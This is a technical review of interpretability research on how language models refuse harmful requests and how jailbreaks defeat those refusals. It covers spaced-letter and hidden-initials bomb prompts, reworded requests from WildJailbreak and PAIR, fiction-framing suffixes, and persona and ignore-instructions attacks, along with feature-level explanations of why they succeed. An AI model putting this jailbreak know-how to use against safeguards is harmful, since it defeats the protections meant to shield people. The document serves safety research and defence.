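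The graph for the opening "I" contained a familiar pathway, in which the model combined the letters into "bomb", activating features for bombs and weapons, which then activated harmful-request and refusal features. But the researchers found no features that seemed specific to making a bomb. The features for the word "bomb" mostly fed directly into the harmful-request features, and the word "make" contributed only weakly to one of the earliest of these.

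This was surprising because, in the other two prompts, the model had refused only when it represented the act of making a bomb. It also suggested that replacing "make" would change little, since the word had so little influence on the refusal. When the researchers replaced it with "detect", the model still refused. Its first sentence said that it wouldn't give advice about "creating explosives or weapons", which the user hadn't asked about.

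| How the prompt gives "bomb" | Asked how to make one | Asked how to detect one |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary spelling | Refuses | Gives safety advice |
| Spaced letters | Refuses | Refuses |
| Hidden initials | Starts to comply, then refuses | Gives safety advice |

The last column shows that spacing the letters makes the model more likely to refuse, although there seems to be no difference in the middle column. The prompts with ordinary spelling also lacked the instruction to answer immediately, but that instruction can't be the cause. Without it, the model still refused the question "How do I detect a B O M B?", which differs from an ordinary question about bomb detection only in its spelling. The model suggested speaking to a counselor if the user was having thoughts of violence.

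The spaced-letter prompt was therefore not an intermediate step between the open request and the jailbreak. If the researchers had used it as the baseline, they would have mixed up what the hidden initials conceal from the model with what the spaced letters add.

They also investigated why the model mentioned creating bombs when the user asked about detecting them. In the graph for the word "creating", the concept of a bomb combined with a tendency to name something harmful that the model would refuse to help with. They tested this by strongly suppressing two supernodes, one at a time, and letting the model finish the sentence.

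| Supernode suppressed | Activity of the "say 'making'" features | What the model then declined to help with |
|---|---|---|
| Say "bomb" | 1% of its original level | "identifying or detecting specific individuals or groups" |
| Assistant refusing | None | "bomb detection" |

Without the bomb features, the model named a different kind of request that it does refuse. Without the refusal features, it described the user's request correctly, although it doesn't normally refuse to discuss bomb detection. Both results fit the supernodes' labels. The researchers conclude that grammatical pressure can lead the model to comply or to refuse. In the hidden-initials jailbreak, it kept the model complying until the end of a sentence, and here the words "I do not provide" committed the model to refusing something.

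These tests explain the wording of the refusal but not the decision to refuse, since the model had already written the opening words and both new endings still complete a refusal. The graph reveals little about that decision. One bomb feature promotes several harmful-request features, but it is more active on the ordinary question about detecting a bomb, which the model answers. When the researchers set this feature aside and traced back from the earliest harmful-request features, they mostly reached error nodes.

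They speculate that spaced letters resemble jailbreaks that the model learned to refuse in training. However, they found no feature for obscured text, or anything similar, to support this. The graph led them to an unexpected behaviour that they could confirm just by prompting the model, but the cause lies in the part of the activations that the features don't capture.

### Rewording a harmful request

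Yeo and colleagues made a similar comparison across many jailbreaks, pairing each with an openly harmful request as the baseline. They took their prompts from WildJailbreak, a synthetic dataset that includes harmful requests reworded to look harmless. Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B each complied with about 70% of these requests. The researchers then used GPT-4o to rewrite each one as an openly harmful request with the same meaning. Gemma refused only 38% of the open versions and Llama 42%. The analysis covers only the pairs in which the model refused the open version.

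They measured how far the activity $A$ of a group of features fell from the open version to the reworded one:

$$\text{relative fall} = \frac{A(\text{open}) - A(\text{reworded})}{A(\text{open})}$$

They did this for the refusal features and the harm features. Only the refusal features had been influential in all seven harm categories.

| Model | Result of the rewording | Fall in refusal features | Fall in harm features |
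|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | Model complied | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| Gemma | Model refused | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Llama | Model complied | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Llama | Model refused | 0.10 | 0.05 |

In both models, the activation of the refusal features fell about four times as much when the jailbreak succeeded as when it failed. We'd expect this if successful rewordings work by keeping those features from activating.

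The harm features hardly changed in Llama, so the model apparently still represented the harmful subject while its refusal features weakened. In Gemma, the harm features lost about half their activity in successful jailbreaks, mostly on the formatting tokens at the end of the prompt. Yeo and colleagues suggest that some of Gemma's harm features affect refusal directly, which would fit their earlier clamping experiment. They also point out that rewordings often obscure harmful verbs and that SAE features tend to be sensitive to particular words.

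In Gemma's failed jailbreaks, harm features fell by 0.30, more than refusal features did, and the model still refused. A moderate loss of harm features is evidently not enough to disable refusal.

The baseline may exaggerate these falls, because GPT-4o sometimes added to the meaning of a request. In one published pair, the reworded prompt asks for a way to run many TikTok accounts and collect videos for data analysis. The baseline version calls the data collection unauthorized and the purpose illicit. Refusal features were 91% less active on the reworded prompt, but the two prompts don't clearly ask for the same thing, so part of the fall may come from alarming words that GPT-4o added. Because GPT-4o converted both successful and failed jailbreaks, these additions don't easily explain the difference between them.

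In a second experiment, Yeo and colleagues also compared successful jailbreaks with harmless requests. They trained two classifiers to separate plainly harmful requests from harmless ones, one using the model's whole activation at a layer and the other using only the refusal features. They then applied both to the successful jailbreaks. On Llama, the whole-activation classifier labeled 97% of the jailbreaks harmful, while the refusal-feature classifier labeled 66% of them harmless. On Gemma, the figures were 48% and 85%. The refusal features therefore often looked much as they do on a harmless request, while the rest of the activation, especially in Llama, still resembled that of a harmful one.

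### Which safety features a rewording lowers

An average over a group of features can hide differences between them. Swain and Dutta (2026), in *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations*, measured features one at a time. They created their pairs with PAIR, an automated attack in which one language model keeps rewording a refused request until the target model complies. They followed ten transcoder features in each of three chat models, two Qwen and one Gemma. For nearly all of these features, ablation had turned at least some refusals into compliance.

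Of these 30 features, 20 became less active in the successful jailbreaks, by up to 80%, and 10 became more active. In Gemma-3-4B, however, the feature whose ablation affected refusals most became 16% more active under attack. A jailbreak can therefore succeed without reducing the activity of a feature that refusals normally depend on.

Swain and Dutta also tried to explain the falls. A feature can be inactive because nothing in the prompt activates it, or because other features are holding it down. To tell these cases apart, they added up the negative input that a feature $f$ receives from active features:

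$$\gamma_f = \sum_{s} |w_{s \to f}|\; \bar{a}_s$$

The sum runs over the active features $s$ with a negative weight $w_{s \to f}$ to $f$, and $\bar{a}_s$ is the average activity of $s$ over the prompt. For the feature whose activity fell by 80%, this negative input was four times as large in the jailbreak as in the refused request. Across the three models, it grew for 19 of the 20 features that became less active. In the toy example, the fiction feature could reduce the activity of the refusal feature in this way.

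The researchers tested whether the negative input matters by amplifying the features that supply it while leaving refused prompts unchanged. At the strongest setting, the target features lost 42% of their activity on average and the model complied with 29% of the prompts. Amplifying random active features in the same layers changed the targets' activity by only 6% and produced compliance on 5% of the prompts. This is good evidence that the features supplying the negative input can weaken refusal, but weaker evidence that they do so by reducing the target features' activity, because they also affect many other features.

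The measured falls also depend on prompt length, since Swain and Dutta average a feature's activity over all the prompt's tokens. If a rewording lengthens the prompt, a feature that is active on only a few words will have a lower average even if it is just as active on those words. However, length alone wouldn't produce the increase in negative input.

Different attacks may weaken different signals. *HARC* (2026) measures harmfulness and refusal as two separate directions in the activations instead of as SAE features. On the prompt tokens, a jailbreak that assigns the model an unrestricted persona weakens only the refusal signal, PAIR weakens only the harmfulness signal, and CodeAttack weakens both. The result for PAIR seems to contradict Swain and Dutta, who found that it lowers the activation of features on which refusals depend. The two results could agree if many of the features that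 fell were harm features or harmful-request features. Such features could have been among the candidates, because Swain and Dutta chose features that were more active on refused prompts than on harmless ones.

### Adding words after the request

A suffix attack adds words after the harmful request and leaves the request itself unchanged, which avoids the problem of whether two versions of a request mean the same thing. Because information passes only forwards, the activations on the words of the request are identical with and without the suffix. Any effect of the suffix must therefore arise on its own tokens or later ones, which limits the possible explanations.

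Yeo and colleagues used suffixes that, for example, present the request as fiction or satire. They had found that GCG, a well-known method that optimizes strings automatically, was ineffective on both models. The full suffixes reduced the activity of the refusal features by 72% in Gemma and 35% in Llama. Clamping the harm features again reduced this activity by about half.

They also added one suffix to the request token by token. In this Gemma example, a single word that framed the request as fiction accounted for a large part of the fall in refusal activity. After that word was added, clamping the harm features had much less effect. They take this as a sign that the word affects refusal features much as lowering the harm features does. A simpler explanation is that the word had left less refusal activity to remove. The result also seems clearer in Gemma than in Llama, where the most influential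 suffix tokens were harder to interpret.

### Paired graphs with a harmless baseline

None of these comparisons of open models uses whole attribution graphs. Wagle, Uddin and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs*, built a pair of graphs for each of 30 attacks on Llama-2-7B-chat. Their baselines were harmless requests, such as asking about cooking techniques or how photosynthesis works. The attack prompts were designed to elicit harmful content through methods such as telling the model to ignore its instructions, giving it a persona, or leading from an innocent topic to a dangerous one.

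Only four attacks succeeded. The researchers judged success by having the model generate ten tokens and checking them for refusal language, which is a weak test. In one of the four responses, the model begins by describing itself as responsible and ethical, and in another it says that it "must point" something out. Either could be the start of a refusal, but Wagle and colleagues report that both go on to give technical content. With only four successes, a single misjudged response would affect every result.

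They matched features between the two graphs of each pair by how similar their activations were, and calculated four measures:

- **Graph deviation** is the share of features without a match.
- **Safety suppression** is the number of features whose activity on the attack prompt is less than half of their activity on the harmless one.
- **Attack emergence** is the number of features active on the attack prompt that have no match in the harmless graph.
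- **Path rerouting** is the relative change in the weights of the 20 strongest paths in the harmless graph.

The weight of a path $p$ is the product of its edge weights, and the change for each path is

$$R(p) = \frac{|W_{\text{attack}}(p) - W_{\text{harmless}}(p)|}{W_{\text{harmless}}(p)}$$

For example, a path with edges of 0.5 and 0.4 has a weight of 0.20. If the attack lowers the second edge to 0.1, the weight falls to 0.05 and $R$ is 0.75.

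| Measure | Correlation with success | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Graph deviation | 0.210 | 0.264 |
| Safety suppression | −0.127 | 0.503 |
| Attack emergence | 0.163 | 0.389 |
| Path rerouting | 0.461 | 0.010 |

Wagle and colleagues conclude that successful jailbreaks route computation around the model's safety mechanisms and don't simply switch them off.

All four successful attacks were among the 11 that led from a harmless topic to a harmful one. In this group, the successes had rerouting values of 0.88 or more, and the failures had values of 0.67 or less. The subject of the request doesn't fully explain this difference. Two of the attacks asked about explosives, and the one that succeeded had a rerouting value of 1.49, compared with 0.63 for the one that failed. But the researchers identified this group and its threshold after seeing the results, and they say the pattern needs replication.

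The correlation also depends on which layers the graphs include. The main graphs cover the first six of the model's 32 layers. When the researchers extended them to the first 16, the correlation fell to 0.213 and was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.258). The rerouting values for individual pairs were almost unrelated to those from the six-layer graphs, so the two versions of the measure don't seem to capture the same thing. Wagle and colleagues blame poor transcoders in some of the added layers, but they also report that the transcoders for two of the original six layers explained only 21% and 44% of the variance.

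The measure is also limited because its edges connect features only at the same token position. The successful attacks move from one topic to another over the course of a prompt, and the model has to use attention to combine the two. Paths within a single position can't show that step, so although the measure may reflect some effect of the attack, it can't show how the model connects cooking to explosives.

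In a larger test, Wagle and colleagues ran 500 more pairs, 42 of them with successful attacks, and got a rerouting value of exactly zero for every one. These zeros don't show whether rerouting matters, because the calculation uses only paths that both graphs share and gives zero when there are none. The pairs combined unrelated topics, such as polar bears and hacking, so their graphs had almost no matching features.

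The researchers also measured the error nodes' contribution on ten samples, using KL divergence, which is zero when two models make identical predictions. The average divergence between the original model and its reconstruction was 0.0014 with error nodes and 46.96 without them. If the original assigned nearly all its probability to one next token, a divergence of 46.96 would mean that the reconstruction gave that token a probability of around $10^{-20}$ (assuming natural logarithms). The researchers present the comparison as proof that error nodes are necessary. It also implies that we can predict very little of what this model will write from the transcoder features alone, which are what the four measures compare.

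### Suppressed compared with what

Wagle and colleagues measure something different from Yeo and colleagues, so their results only seem to contradict each other. Wagle and colleagues find no relation between the suppression of safety features and jailbreak success, while Yeo and colleagues find that refusal features lose far more activity in successful jailbreaks than in failed ones.

Wagle and colleagues compare each attack with a harmless request. A refusal feature should be nearly inactive on a question about cooking, so the attack can't lower it much further. In the toy example, the refusal feature rises from 0 on the cake request to 2 on the jailbreak, so their measure would not count it as suppressed. It would count the baking feature, which falls from 7 to 1, because the definition of "safety suppression" doesn't require a feature to be related to safety. The count of suppressed features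 was zero in 23 of the 30 pairs.

Yeo and colleagues compare each jailbreak with an undisguised request that the model refuses. The refusal features are active on that request, so the comparison can detect whether the jailbreak lowers their activation. Both findings could be true of the same model and even of the same jailbreak.

The lack of correlation is therefore not evidence against the view that jailbreaks suppress refusal features. It also doesn't support the claim that the attacks bypass safety features while leaving them active, because Wagle and colleagues never identified any refusal features. To test that claim, they would need to measure refusal features on the jailbreak, the undisguised harmful request and the harmless request. Testing a harmless request in the same disguise as the harmful one would also help, since that comparison revealed the effect of the spacing in the spaced-letter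 case.

### Repairing a jailbroken response

If a comparison has found the features that made a jailbreak succeed, reversing their changes should restore the refusal. Wagle and colleagues tested this on their four successful attacks by ablating, for each one, the three features that had emerged most strongly compared with the harmless prompt. None of the four responses became a refusal. Their abstract mentions interventions that improve the model's robustness, but they describe no experiment in which an intervention did so.

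They take the failures as a sign that the attacks spread their effects over many features. This is plausible, since the three features made up only about 15% of the emerged activity. But they chose those features by activity rather than by effect on the output, so they may have picked the wrong ones. The baseline also matters, because features that emerge relative to a cooking question include all those for the harmful subject, and removing these could make the model less likely to refuse.

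Restoring the features that a jailbreak has weakened is a more direct test, but restoring them one at a time has also failed. Swain and Dutta returned individual features to their activity on the refused request and, in a separate test, weakened the features that were suppressing them. Refusals rarely, if ever, returned after either change. This fits the evidence from ablations that several features jointly produce a refusal.

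Assogba and colleagues had more success by changing many features together. They calculated the average change that wrappers caused in each feature on the words of the request, then reversed that change in selected features while the model responded. In four chat models with two to nine billion parameters, this made jailbreaks less effective and balanced safety and general ability better than the same method applied to whole activations. The method also helped against rewordings, although the researchers had selected the features using only wrappers. An effective defence often required changing tens to hundreds of features, and making the models safer also made them worse at following instructions.

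These results are the best evidence that the changes found by comparing a jailbreak with an open request help the jailbreak succeed. They don't show that the defence undoes the change made by any particular jailbreak, because the method adds the same vector to the activations on every prompt once the features and strength are fixed. Some of the benefit may come from making the model more likely to refuse in general, which could work even if the comparison had misidentified why the jailbreak works.

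## Judging whether the trace is true of the model

In the bleach-and-ammonia case, Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote the advertisement after researchers suppressed its features for the danger of mixing the two chemicals. This is good evidence that those features helped cause the refusal. It is weaker evidence that the model goes through the steps in the diagram, and it doesn't show whether the diagram contains everything the refusal needs. Researchers use "faithful" for all three properties, so two studies can call their results faithful and mean different things.

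### Three meanings of "faithful"

- **Changing the features changes refusal.** Yeo and colleagues call a set of features faithful if raising or lowering its activity changes the model's tendency to refuse.
- **The circuit alone reproduces the behaviour.** Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026), in *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, disrupt the whole model except for one circuit. They call the circuit faithful if it recovers at least 85% of what the disruption removed.
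- **The steps shown are the steps taken.** Ameisen and colleagues call this mechanistic faithfulness. They measure it by making the same change in the original model and in the local replacement model, then comparing the responses.

A trace can pass the first two tests and fail the third. Suppose a graph shows a bombs feature activating a harmful-request feature, which activates a refusal feature. Model A works this way, but in model B the bombs feature activates both other features directly, and the harmful-request feature has no effect on refusal.

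| Test | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | Refuses | Refuses |
| Bombs feature ablated | Complies | Complies |
| Everything except the three features disrupted | Refuses | Refuses |
| Harmful-request feature ablated | Complies | Refuses |

Only the last test can distinguish the models, because it changes the middle step. Lindsey and colleagues ran a test like this by suppressing the harmful-request features in the bleach-and-ammonia case, and the model wrote something like a public safety announcement. Most ablations in open models measure only whether the model still refuses, so they are evidence about the first meaning.

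### How much of the computation the features capture

Running the replacement model without corrections tests a whole dictionary for the second kind of faithfulness. The best replacement for Ameisen and colleagues' 18-layer research model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The prompts were snippets of ordinary text, and the research model had been pretrained but not safety-trained, so we can't infer from this result how often a replacement for a chat model would refuse the same requests as the original. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had nearly twice the reconstruction error of the one for the research model (21.7%, compared with 11.5%), so we shouldn't assume it would do better.

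This test is demanding, because one bad error anywhere in the network can change the output. The completeness and replacement scores that Ameisen and colleagues use are softer. Completeness gives credit for each step that features account for, while replacement counts only influence that leads all the way back to the prompt. These are the scores for one example prompt:

| Kind of transcoder | Completeness | Replacement |
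|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The replacement scores differ much more than the completeness scores because errors accumulate along a path. If error nodes supply a fifth of the input at every step, features account for $0.8^2 = 0.64$ of the influence over two steps and $0.8^4 = 0.41$ over four. Per-layer graphs have longer paths, so features account for less of the influence in them. For the same reason, a refusal computed in many steps is harder to trace than one computed in a few, even if the features are equally good.

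*CLT-Forge* reports higher scores than Anthropic's, about 0.95 for completeness and 0.8 for replacement, with open transcoders for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. The two sets of scores are only loosely comparable because the models and prompts differ. Scores can also be far worse. Wagle and colleagues' graphs of Llama-2-7B-chat, for example, predicted almost nothing without their error nodes.

The simplified supernode diagrams leave out much more than the graphs do. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately don't measure whether these diagrams are sufficient, because the diagrams often omit necessary but uninteresting parts, such as features that recognize a prompt as a maths problem. The bleach-and-ammonia diagram is simplified in the same way, so it is not evidence that its seven groups of features would produce a refusal by themselves.

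Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they say this is hard to quantify. They present their published cases as successes and call them a biased sample. A graph can be satisfying and wrong, so the estimate is not an accuracy rate, but it affects how far we should generalize from the published refusals. The method works best when a few recognizable features account for most of the model's behavior and attention plays a simple part. If some refusals work differently, they are more likely to be among the prompts where the graphs didn't give satisfying insight, and the two-stage account could look more universal than it is.

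### Predicted and actual effects of interventions

Ameisen and colleagues used the research model to check how well graphs predict the effects of ablations. On 20 prompts, they ablated every feature in the graph and recorded the change in the output. A feature's total influence in the graph, along paths of every length, predicted this change best, followed by its direct edge to the output and then its activity.

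They then compared one feature's influence on another in the graph with how much the second feature's activity changed when they ablated the first. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean that the graph ranked all the effects correctly by size. This is a fairly good result, but two choices made a high correlation easier to get. The comparison ignores signs, so it misses cases where the graph shows one feature promoting another that it actually suppresses. The ablations also used constrained patching over a short range of layers, which guarantees some of the direct effects.

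The strictest test used a wider range of changes. The researchers changed the activations in the original model and in the local replacement model in the same way, then compared how the activations in later layers shifted. One layer later, the two shifts had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. These figures fit together, because two shifts of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.8 differ by

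$$\frac{\lVert u - v \rVert^2}{\lVert u \rVert^2} = 2 - 2 \times 0.8 = 0.4$$

Over more layers, the shifts gradually diverged in direction, and their sizes could become very different. Larger dictionaries were worse on size and slightly worse on direction, even though they matched the original's output more often, so a better match to the output does not guarantee more accurate steps. The researchers suspect that frozen normalization explains much of the error in size. In the original model, a change that makes the residual stream longer also increases the number the stream is divided by, which dampens the change. The local replacement model keeps that number fixed.

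These results suggest that a link between features in nearby layers is more trustworthy than a chain that runs through most of the model. In the refusal cases, the interventions test only coarse predictions. The researchers change whole groups of features at once, often by large amounts, and check whether other groups and the response change in the expected direction. Ameisen and colleagues conclude that their descriptions may be accurate at a very coarse level but have substantial room to improve.

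Even a transcoder with no reconstruction error on its training text might compute its outputs differently from the original MLP layers. The difference would show up on unfamiliar text. This matters especially for jailbreaks, because many are written to be unlike ordinary requests.

### Features that stay off

Comparing a jailbreak with a baseline prompt can reveal refusal features that stayed inactive on the jailbreak and are therefore missing from its graph. Ameisen and colleagues suggest another approach, which is to ablate active features and see which inactive ones become active. This search would find features like Prakash and colleagues' dormant features, which became active when others were ablated.

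Global weights, which describe connections that hold across prompts, don't solve the problem, because the scaling that removes accidental connections can also remove real ones. Suppose a fiction feature suppresses a refusal feature so strongly that the two are never active together. The scaled weight is then zero, and the analysis discards the connection that explains why the model complied.

### What attention layers contribute to refusal

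Frozen attention is probably the most serious gap for refusal. Ameisen and colleagues chose case studies in which attention isn't central, and say that in many other cases freezing attention makes their graphs "essentially useless". For a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph shows that the model answers "B" because of a feature on the correct option, but not how the model knew that 1945 was correct. In the refusal cases, attention has to combine "bleach" with "ammonia", and in the hidden-initials jailbreak it has to combine "make one" with "BOMB".

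Evidence from October 2026 suggests that attention does much of the work of telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026), in *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, measured how each attention and MLP layer contributes to the refusal direction $r$ in four open chat models, which have between 2 and 24 billion parameters. Since the residual stream is a sum, they could split $r$ into one contribution per layer:

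$$\alpha_c = \frac{\left(\bar{o}_c(H) - \bar{o}_c(B)\right) \cdot r}{\lVert r \rVert^2}$$

Here $\bar{o}_c(H)$ and $\bar{o}_c(B)$ are the average outputs of layer $c$ on harmful and harmless prompts. In all four models, the largest individual contributions came from attention layers. Several of these layers wrote towards refusal on harmful prompts, but on harmless ones they wrote nothing along $r$ or wrote against it. The MLP layers generally wrote towards refusal on both kinds of prompt.

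With invented numbers for one layer of each kind, the pattern looks like this:

| Layer | Push towards refusal, harmful prompt | Push towards refusal, harmless prompt | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 3 | −1 | 4 |
| MLP | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 5 | 1 | 4 |

If the model refuses whenever the total exceeds 4, both layers are necessary for the refusal, but only the attention layer distinguishes the two prompts. This may help explain another result from Siu and colleagues. They found that removing the refusal direction from the outputs of only 28–48% of the layers produced 88–101% of the full effect on refusal. In every model, they selected more MLP layers than attention layers. In Phi-4-mini, they selected nine MLP layers and two attention layers.

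Two MLP layers in Qwen3-4B were exceptions to this pattern, with negative contributions that reduced the difference between harmful and harmless prompts. The method counts only what each layer writes directly along $r$, but an attention layer can copy a difference that earlier MLP layers computed at another position, for example by recognizing the word "bomb". The MLP layers could therefore still contain harm features. The method also measures whole layers, so individual features within an MLP layer might distinguish the prompts even if the layer's total contribution hardly differs between them.

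### Why this matters for graphs that replace only MLP layers

Transcoder features replace the MLP layers, so the constant push towards refusal can appear in a graph as features that promote "I". In the example, the MLP layer supplies 40% of the push towards refusal on the harmful prompt, but it pushes just as hard on the harmless one. A researcher who sees only one graph could mistake this push for the reason the model refused this request. A graph of a closely matched harmless request would help expose the mistake.

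How much the unexplained attention patterns matter depends on how attention separates the two kinds of prompt, and Siu and colleagues' measurements don't settle that. A head could attend to the same place on every prompt and copy "bomb" from one and "cake" from another, which a graph would show. Or the head could attend differently depending on the request.

For example, suppose the bombs feature has an activity of 3 on both "How do I make a bomb?" and "How do I detect a bomb?". In the toy graph from earlier, a head placed half of its attention on "bomb", which gave an edge of 1.5 to the harmful-request feature. If the head places only 5% of its attention there when the verb is "detect", the edge is about 0.14. An error node adds 0.5 in each case, and the harmful-request feature has a threshold of 1, so it is active only for "make". The graph would attribute this activation to the bombs feature.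 The word "make" might not appear in the graph, even though changing it to "detect" turned the harmful-request feature off.

### Tracing where attention goes

To explain an attention pattern, researchers have to explain the scores behind it. Leaving out a scaling constant, a head at position $t$ gives position $s$ the score

$$q_{ts} = x_t^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_s$$

The matrix $W_{QK}$ determines which combinations of vectors attract attention. If both vectors are sums of features plus errors, the score splits into one term for each pair of features, together with terms that involve the errors:

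$$q_{ts} = \sum_i \sum_j a_i(t)\, a_j(s)\; d_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, d_j + \text{error terms}$$

In the example, a "make" feature with an activity of 2 at the end of the prompt could pair with the bombs feature. If $d_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, d_j$ is 0.5 for this pair, the pair adds $2 \times 3 \times 0.5 = 3$ to the score of "bomb". If the only other position also has a score of 3, each position gets half the attention. When "detect" replaces "make", the pair adds nothing, so the score of "bomb" falls to 0 and its share of the attention falls to $1/(1 + e^3)$, or about 5%. The trace would now show that "make" was responsible.

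Ameisen and colleagues proposed working with pairs of features but warned that there would be too many of them. Claude 3.5 Haiku has 235 active features on a typical token, which gives up to about 55,000 pairs for one head and one pair of positions. Several heads may also perform one function together, and explaining them separately could then be misleading.

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explains attention patterns through interactions between features and adds this information to attribution graphs. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) instead locates the small parts of the query and key spaces that carry a particular kind of information. It measures how much each part adds to an attention score and how much of the score remains unexplained. Like error nodes, this remainder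 shows how incomplete an explanation is. One of the paper's examples is binding, which is how a model keeps track of which things belong together. The failure to connect "make one" with "BOMB" may be a binding problem, though the paper isn't about refusal.

These methods could help test the unexplained parts of the hidden-initials jailbreak, including the role of the new-sentence features in directing attention. But most of the refusal graphs described so far freeze attention, and *CLT-Forge* lists attention as a next step for its own graphs.

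### A circuit of attention heads and MLP layers

Researchers can trace the connections between a model's attention heads and MLP layers instead of splitting the model into features. This loses most of the feature labels, but the circuit can run inside the original model, which allows a stricter test of whether it is sufficient. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu did this for refusal in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in September 2026.

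They compared a normal run on a harmful prompt with a run in which they removed the refusal direction from every layer. They then looked for connections that could restore the model's position along that direction at one middle layer. For any measure $m$, such as that position or the log-odds of refusing, they calculated a circuit's sufficiency $F$ and necessity $N$:

$$F = \frac{m(\text{circuit only}) - m(\text{disrupted})}{m(\text{normal}) - m(\text{disrupted})}, \qquad N = \frac{m(\text{normal}) - m(\text{circuit disrupted})}{m(\text{normal}) - m(\text{disrupted})}$$

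A circuit with 699 of the 260,956 possible connections had an $F$ of 99% and an $N$ of 94% for the position along the refusal direction. To see what happens to complete responses, the researchers used the 3,000 highest-ranked connections.

| Condition | Refusals of 64 harmful prompts |
|---|---|
| Normal run | 93.8% |
| Refusal direction removed everywhere | 6.3% |
| The same, but the 3,000 connections keep their normal values | 95.3% |
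| Normal run, but the 3,000 connections take their disrupted values | 20.3% |

The connections are therefore sufficient for refusal under this disruption and largely necessary for it. Disrupting them lowered the average log-odds of refusing at the end of the prompt from 4.9 to −9.7, while disrupting each of three matched random control sets left the average between 4.5 and 4.7.

Next, the researchers kept the chosen connections disrupted and restored only the activation's coordinate along the refusal direction at the middle layer, a single number for each prompt token. This raised the log-odds to 4.1, recovering 94% of the loss. Nearly all of the circuit's effect on this measure therefore passes through that coordinate. This result goes further than showing that steering works, because it tests a particular intermediate step.

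The main limitation is that the researchers defined the disruption using the refusal direction. The circuit they found rebuilds that direction after it is removed, and it may leave out steps that a model needs to tell a bomb request from a cake request. They acknowledge that the experiment doesn't identify how a harmful prompt normally produces the coordinate along that direction. The restoration test also measures only the start of the response, and the study covers only one model.

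Their parallel experiments on sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with the user, show that the result depends on the choice of disruption. Steering along a sycophancy direction roughly halved the model's average sycophancy score. The researchers also compared runs in which ordinary instructions asked for sycophantic or non-sycophantic answers. Swapping only the coordinate along that direction between runs removed 30% of the difference in the model's preferences, while swapping the whole activation at that layer removed 81%. Steering along a direction can therefore change behaviour substantially even when the direction explains less than a third of a change produced by ordinary instructions. The equivalent test for refusal would swap the coordinate between a harmful request and a closely matched harmless one.

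The researchers also traced how steering against refusal affects the later layers. Steering lowered refusals from 98% to 3%. When it could act only through 8,000 selected connections, refusals still fell to 9%, but when it could act only through a random set of the same size, they stayed at 98%. This is convincing evidence that the selected connections carry the effect of steering. The researchers point out that it doesn't show that the unsteered model uses those connections to refuse.

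Their circuit is better tested for sufficiency than any of the feature diagrams, but it is much less informative. It can show that an attention head's output matters to a later MLP layer, but not whether that output represents a weapon, a harmful request or the decision to decline.

### Whether SAE features are the right units

Features make a trace readable, but a dictionary may divide the model's activity in the wrong places. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Each feature for producing the word covered only some of the contexts, and larger dictionaries had narrower features. Researchers work around this by merging features into supernodes, but supernodes with the same name may contain different features on different prompts, which makes it hard to tell whether two refusals share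 a mechanism. It is somewhat reassuring that Anthropic found several dozen individual features that were influential across many harmful prompts.

Feature labels can also be wrong. When the researchers studied how models add two-digit numbers, they could check each label against every possible sum, and they found many mistakes in labels they had based on example texts. For instance, they had labeled a feature for adding 6 and 9 as one that represents the result. No such check exists for harm, and they expect the problem to be much worse for "dozens of gradations of refusal features".

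In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a more practical reason for doubt. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, then tested them on kinds of jailbreak that hadn't appeared in training. They had hoped a probe limited to a few SAE features would generalize better, because it would have less opportunity to rely on accidental patterns in the training data. But the SAE probes did worse than ordinary probes on the whole activation, which were nearly perfect. Partly because of this result, the team lowered the priority of fundamental SAE research.

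Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected that even a perfect dictionary might not produce better probes, since classifiers that use only a few concepts don't necessarily generalize better. Neel Nanda, one of the team, answered that such a large gap still suggests a failure to find the right concepts, either because the SAEs are poor or because harmful intent isn't a true concept for the model. For tracing, the objection seems right. An ordinary probe can use any information that distinguishes harmful prompts, including information that has no effect on whether the model refuses. Its success therefore doesn't show that SAE features are the wrong units for a trace, though the SAE probes' failure removes one piece of evidence that might have supported using them.

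### Detecting harm and predicting refusal

Yeo and colleagues seem to have found the opposite when they compared the two classifiers described earlier, an ordinary probe on the whole activation and a probe on refusal features. On a mixture of jailbreaks and plainly harmful requests, the refusal-feature probe had higher average accuracy, 86% versus 68% on Gemma-2-2B and 75% versus 51% on Llama-3.1-8B.

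The two studies define a correct probe answer differently. In Yeo and colleagues' study, all the test jailbreaks had succeeded, meaning the model had in effect treated them as harmless, and a probe was correct if it labeled them harmless too. In the DeepMind study, a probe was correct if it labeled a jailbreak harmful. The table scores Yeo and colleagues' jailbreak results both ways.

| Probe | Correct if the right label is "harmless" | Correct if the right label is "harmful" |
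|---|---|---|
| Gemma, ordinary | 52% | 48% |
| Gemma, refusal features | 85% | 15% |
| Llama, ordinary | 3% | 97% |
| Llama, refusal features | 66% | 34% |

The ordinary probe performs best on both models under DeepMind's scoring, so the results don't conflict. DeepMind's task is to detect whether the user wants something harmful, while Yeo and colleagues' task is closer to predicting whether the model will refuse. A reader of the DeepMind post had suggested the second task as a fairer test of SAEs, because it concerns what the model will do rather than how people classify the prompt.

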